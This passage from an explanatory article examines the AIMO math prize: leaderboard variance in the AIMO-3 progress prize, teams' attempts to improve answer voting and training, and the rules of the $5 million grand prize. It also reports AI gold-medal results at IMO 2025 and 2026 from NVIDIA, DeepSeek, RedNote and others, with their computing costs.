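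The same arithmetic explains how high-variance entries could win places. A steady program that averages 41, with a standard deviation of 1, reaches 45 about once in 4,300 runs, while an erratic one that averages 39.3, with a standard deviation of 2.5, reaches it about once in 53. Nakago gives a similar example in which four of 200 high-variance entries reach 45, leaving a steadier program with almost no chance of first place. Averaging the private runs should have weakened this effect, but he reports that high-variance solutions still won.

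Luck may account for much of the leaderboard score of 46, too. A program like Nitarach's would score 46 or more about once in 7,500 runs. He submitted 42 times, so thousands of teams could easily have made 7,500 runs of similar programs between them. The best publicly shared program had an advertised score of 44, but Nakago found that its results varied widely. Nitarach's program, which he built on a pipeline by the same author, averaged 39.3.

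### Attempts to close the gap

One way to improve on voting is to have the model compare solutions. Yoshihara's team considered GenSelect, which AIMO-2's winners had developed but left out of their entry. The team saw a potential gain of eight points when the model compared four solutions at a time, but the results varied too much, so they left it out too.

The team also considered recursive aggregation, in which the model reads several complete attempts, writes a better solution, and repeats the process with the new solutions. This could in principle solve a problem that every first attempt got wrong. Nakago cites research in which the method approached pass@N after enough rounds. Yoshihara gives an expected gain of 16.9%, but putting several long attempts into one prompt used too much of the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once. The team's final entry used an ordinary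 vote.

Speeding up the model was more practical. At a temperature of 1.0, a small helper model like the one in the AIMO-2 winner's program cut the time for fifty practice problems from 342 minutes to 253, which brought the program within the five-hour limit.

Training helped less. Yoshihara's team fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on 22,287 solutions from other strong open models. The model's accuracy when voting over eight attempts rose from 77.9% to 78.6%, less than half a problem in fifty, but the share of problems it answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 92.3% to 90.9%. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, reached 78.8% with voting and 44 on the public leaderboard. This version took longer to write its solutions, so the team did not submit it as the final entry.

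Fidaner trained the model on 1,788 of its own solutions, with extra weight on hard problems. According to FriendliAI's page, the number of correct attempts on hard problems rose from about two in eight to about four. This helps voting, because an answer with four of eight votes can at worst tie in an unweighted count. The standard deviation between runs also fell from 2.0 to 1.0. A smaller spread helps with the overall progress prize only if the average is already close to 47.

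Another option is a stricter rule for stopping. *Solving International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-OSS-120B (AIMO3)*, by a participant who writes as cyberzzhhss, describes a program that requires at least six usable answers, five votes for the leader and a clear margin over the runner-up before it stops. One problem took 36 attempts before the right answer had enough support. The program solved all ten of its test problems, but Nitarach's standard program also solved all ten in his local test, so a perfect score on so few problems gives little evidence about whether the extra caution would help in the competition.

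Nakago also proposes changing the competition so that programs can see all the problems at the start. They could then spend their time where it was most useful, and the order of the problems would no longer matter. But teams might find it easier to extract information about the hidden problems through their leaderboard scores. He also suggests letting programs submit several answers with a confidence for each. This could give partial credit for a right answer that loses the vote, or for the three right answers that o3-preview ranked second in the AIMO-2 test, although the scoring would be harder to understand.

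## The $5 million grand prize for IMO gold

The 47-point rule does not apply to the $5 million grand prize, which AIMO Prize lists as a separate award. A team could therefore win the grand prize without ever having scored 47, and scoring 47 would not earn a team any share of it.

To win the $5 million, a publicly shared model must reach gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition, according to XTX Markets. AIMO Prize's proposed design principles also require the model to receive the problems in the same format as human contestants and to write solutions that people can read, so that an expert panel can grade them by the usual olympiad criteria. In a discussion he started at the launch, Renshaw called this a big difference from the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier project in which programs read and write formal statements that a computer can check.

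Under these principles, entrants must have followed the public sharing protocol by the time AIMO awards the prize. A company could therefore compete with a private model and then publish it before the award.

### Fifty answers and six proofs

At the IMO, each of the six proofs is worth up to seven points, for a total of 42. The score needed for gold depends on how the contestants do that year. It was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

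| | Overall progress prize in AIMO-3 | Grand prize |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 50 whole-number answers | Written proofs, six at the IMO |
| Marking | Right or wrong | Partial credit from expert graders |
| Threshold | 47 of 50 (94%) | IMO gold: 35 of 42 (83%) in 2025, 29 of 42 (69%) in 2026 |
| Computing power | One H100 GPU for five hours | No limit in the published terms |
| Money | $1,589,248 | $5 million |

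A contestant can win gold despite scoring zero on a problem. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists a British team member who got full marks on four problems, one point on the sixth and none on the third, and won gold with a total of 29.

The simple model of equal, independent chances on every problem also shows the effect of the gold threshold. The table does not count partial credit, although a program with four full solutions (28 points) would have been one point short of gold in 2026.

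| Chance of solving each problem | At least 47 of 50 | At least five of six (35 points) | At least four of six (28 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 1 in 100,000 | 38% | 71% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 66% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 89% | 98% |
| 0.94 | 65% | 95% | Over 99% |

A program that solves 80% of problems would usually get at least 35 points at the IMO and almost never reach 47 in an AIMO competition. This does not make gold the easier prize, because no real program has the same success rate on both tests. All IMO problems are hard, while AIMO-3 started at national-olympiad level, and a program can find the right answer without being able to prove it.

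### Gold medals for closed models in 2025

AI systems first reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025). Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35. Google had its solutions officially graded. OpenAI did not formally enter, and three former IMO medalists checked its proofs, according to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*.

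Neither company could claim the $5 million, since neither had publicly shared its model. They also had far more freedom with hardware than a Kaggle team. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said OpenAI's result took a lot of computing power but did not disclose the cost. The IMO's organisers could not confirm how much computing power either model had used, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

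Four months later, in November 2025, DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that it had matched the gold-medal score on that year's IMO problems, again using a lot of computing power. The Independent's *China’s DeepSeek releases first AI capable of top score at maths Olympiad* called it the first open model to reach this level. But DeepSeek tested the model itself after the contest, and the grand prize requires a result from an approved competition.

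The model would not have been much use to a team in AIMO-3 either. Its files take up 689 gigabytes, according to *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025), so it would need nine H100s just to hold its parameters, and AIMO-3 allowed only one.

### NVIDIA's open system at IMO 2026

In July 2026 an open system earned a gold-medal score from the IMO's graders. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA built it from three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. The first was the standard release. The team trained the second on about 415,000 examples of writing, correcting and judging proofs, more than half of them judgments. They trained the third by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron could solve on only some attempts.

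The system worked in ordinary mathematical language, without code, proof-checking software or internet access. It handled each problem like this:

1. The three versions wrote 384 proofs between them, following eight sets of instructions that suggested different strategies.
2. The two specially trained versions judged every proof eight times each, giving it 1 if it was complete and correct, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had fatal ones.
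3. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were 1.
4. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best and sent each one back to all three versions with up to eight critiques. This produced 192 revised proofs for another round of judging.
5. It stopped after a round in which a proof passed, or after eight rounds.
6. If more than one version had produced an accepted proof, all three versions graded these finalists on the IMO's seven-point scale, 16 times each, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

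This judging replaces the majority vote that the AIMO programs use, which would not work for proofs. Two proofs can reach the same conclusion by different routes, and one of them may be wrong. The system therefore has to examine each proof, which takes up to 6,144 judgments for the 384 proofs from the first round.

The team deliberately set a strict requirement of 16 perfect judgments. They tested it on 300 proofs from a practice run, using models from three other companies as a separate jury. The requirement let through 1.1% of the proofs the jury judged wrong, but also excluded 81.3% of those it judged right. When the team lowered the requirement to 14 out of 16, the system accepted 17% of the wrong proofs. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one loses time, since the system can still revise or submit it later.

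Even unanimous judgments could be mistaken. In the practice run, the jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs the system accepted. One proof got six points out of seven because of a small formal gap. The other got zero because it relied on a symmetry that does not exist, an error that went unnoticed in all 16 judgments.

At the IMO, the system scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold.

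| Problem | Official points | GPU-hours until the submitted proof was ready | GPU-hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 613 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The four complete proofs were worth 28 points, so the medal depended on the one point earned on each of Problems 3 and 6. The same score would have been five points short of gold in 2025.

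The system never accepted a proof of Problem 3 or Problem 6, so it submitted its best attempts, which it still overrated. Its own grades, scaled to the IMO's 42 points, implied a total of about 32, as did the grades an outside jury gave later. The official total was 30, and the whole difference came from these two problems. Because models from different companies made the same error, Moshkov and colleagues suspect that AI graders share a blind spot, which adding more graders would not remove.

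More time helped the system only a little. It had all six of its submissions within 100 minutes and did not improve on them in the rest of the four and a half hours allowed for each day's three problems. The team let it continue after the deadline, and after almost eight and a half hours it produced a new proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this proof four points, working without the official marking scheme.

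NVIDIA published both specially trained versions, their training data and code, the proofs it submitted and the program that ran the search. The standard version was already available. NVIDIA also released 200 new olympiad-level problems for testing other systems.

### 800 GPU-hours per problem

The system used about 4,800 GPU-hours on six problems, or 800 per problem. An AIMO-3 program had five GPU-hours for fifty problems, or 0.1 per problem, 8,000 times less. The gap in computing power is even wider because NVIDIA used GB200 GPUs, which are newer and faster than the H100 in AIMO-3.

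Much of NVIDIA's total GPU time did not affect the result, because each round continued after the winning proof had appeared. The average falls to 244 GPU-hours per problem if we count only the time until the submitted proofs were ready. But even Problem 1, the quickest, took 12 GPU-hours, more than twice what AIMO-3 allowed for all fifty problems. Nemotron 3 Ultra also would not have fitted on the H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model would take up about 275 gigabytes with its parameters stored in 4 bits each.

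This largely explains how an open system could win gold while the progress prize stayed unclaimed. AIMO-3 teams had time for only a few attempts per problem and no reliable way to recognise a right answer, whereas NVIDIA could run hundreds of attempts and thousands of judgments on a single problem. NVIDIA's system could also do badly on two of its six problems and still win gold, while an AIMO team could miss only three of 50.

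NVIDIA tested larger first rounds on 30 practice problems. Doubling the number of proofs by the version trained with reinforcement learning, from 128 to 256, raised the jury's total for the best-ranked proofs only from 135 points to 139, out of a possible 210. Adding 64 proofs by the other trained version, at about the same cost as the doubling, raised it to 159. The two versions tended to solve different problems.

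A much cheaper test suggests that a huge budget may not be necessary. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cline, tested eight models on the IMO 2026 problems. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, at a cost of 12 cents for all six problems. But Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, while the 12 cents covers only a single run. The score is therefore closer to pass@N than to a contest result, because the graders chose the best proof for the model. The graders were also AI models, and the score was only one point above the gold cutoff, so a two-point overestimate like the one in NVIDIA's test would have been enough to turn a silver into a gold.

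DeepSeek V4 Flash would also have been too large for AIMO-3, because its 284 billion parameters would take up about 142 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The memory limit excluded the best open models, regardless of what they cost to run.

NVIDIA's gold medal does not show that its system would score 47 in AIMO-3 with the same hardware. The system failed on two of the IMO's six problems, and some AIMO-3 problems are about as difficult.

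### The perfect scores of 2026

Two Chinese companies, RedNote, which runs a social network, and the technology company Huawei, each reported full marks of 42 at the same IMO, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

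RedNote's result was the closest yet to a perfect score from an open model. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company had promised to release its model, dots-note-3.0, "in the near future". Dots studio, which develops the model, published weights on 14 August, and its *dots3-note Preview* describes them as the first open-weight model in the family.

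But DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) explains that the studio used a separate branch of the model at the IMO, running it inside an internal program that wrote proofs, used tools to evaluate them and then improved them. The August release is therefore a related model, not the system that scored a perfect 42. AFP mentions no plan by Huawei to release its system, Celia.

Other perfect scores came from unofficial tests. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported 42 points for each, but Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, scored 35 in Cline's test. Kimi K3 might look like an exception among these closed systems because Moonshot has released the weights of earlier models. None of the perfect scores was both officially graded and earned by a system that anyone can download and run.

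### Whether anyone has won

The grand prize appears to be unclaimed as of December 2026. There is no known announcement of a winner, or of a decision by AIMO to approve IMO 2026 as a qualifying competition. A gold-medal score at the IMO does not automatically count, because the AIMO Prize runs independently of the IMO. It does hope to work with IMO members in awarding its prizes.

If AIMO accepted the 2026 contest, NVIDIA would have a strong case. It has an official gold-medal score and has published the models and code that earned it. RedNote scored higher but would first have to release the system it used. Moshkov and colleagues mention the AIMO Prize only in a footnote, as one of two initiatives that made the IMO a test for AI, and do not claim the money.

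AIMO has also started a competition that looks more like the grand prize. On 26 June 2026, three weeks before the IMO, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with six IMO-style problems and experts to grade the proofs. It allows only fully open models, whose developers publish their training data and code as well as their weights. Teams have to start from the OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus families, which excludes Nemotron, gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese models that led in AIMO-2. The announcement does not mention the $5 million.

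The results of the June competition are less clear. NII's notice for its event on 21 July names Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University as the winner of AIMO's ProofPilot Prize. The prize's name would suit a proof-writing contest, but the notice does not connect the prize with the June competition or give a score.
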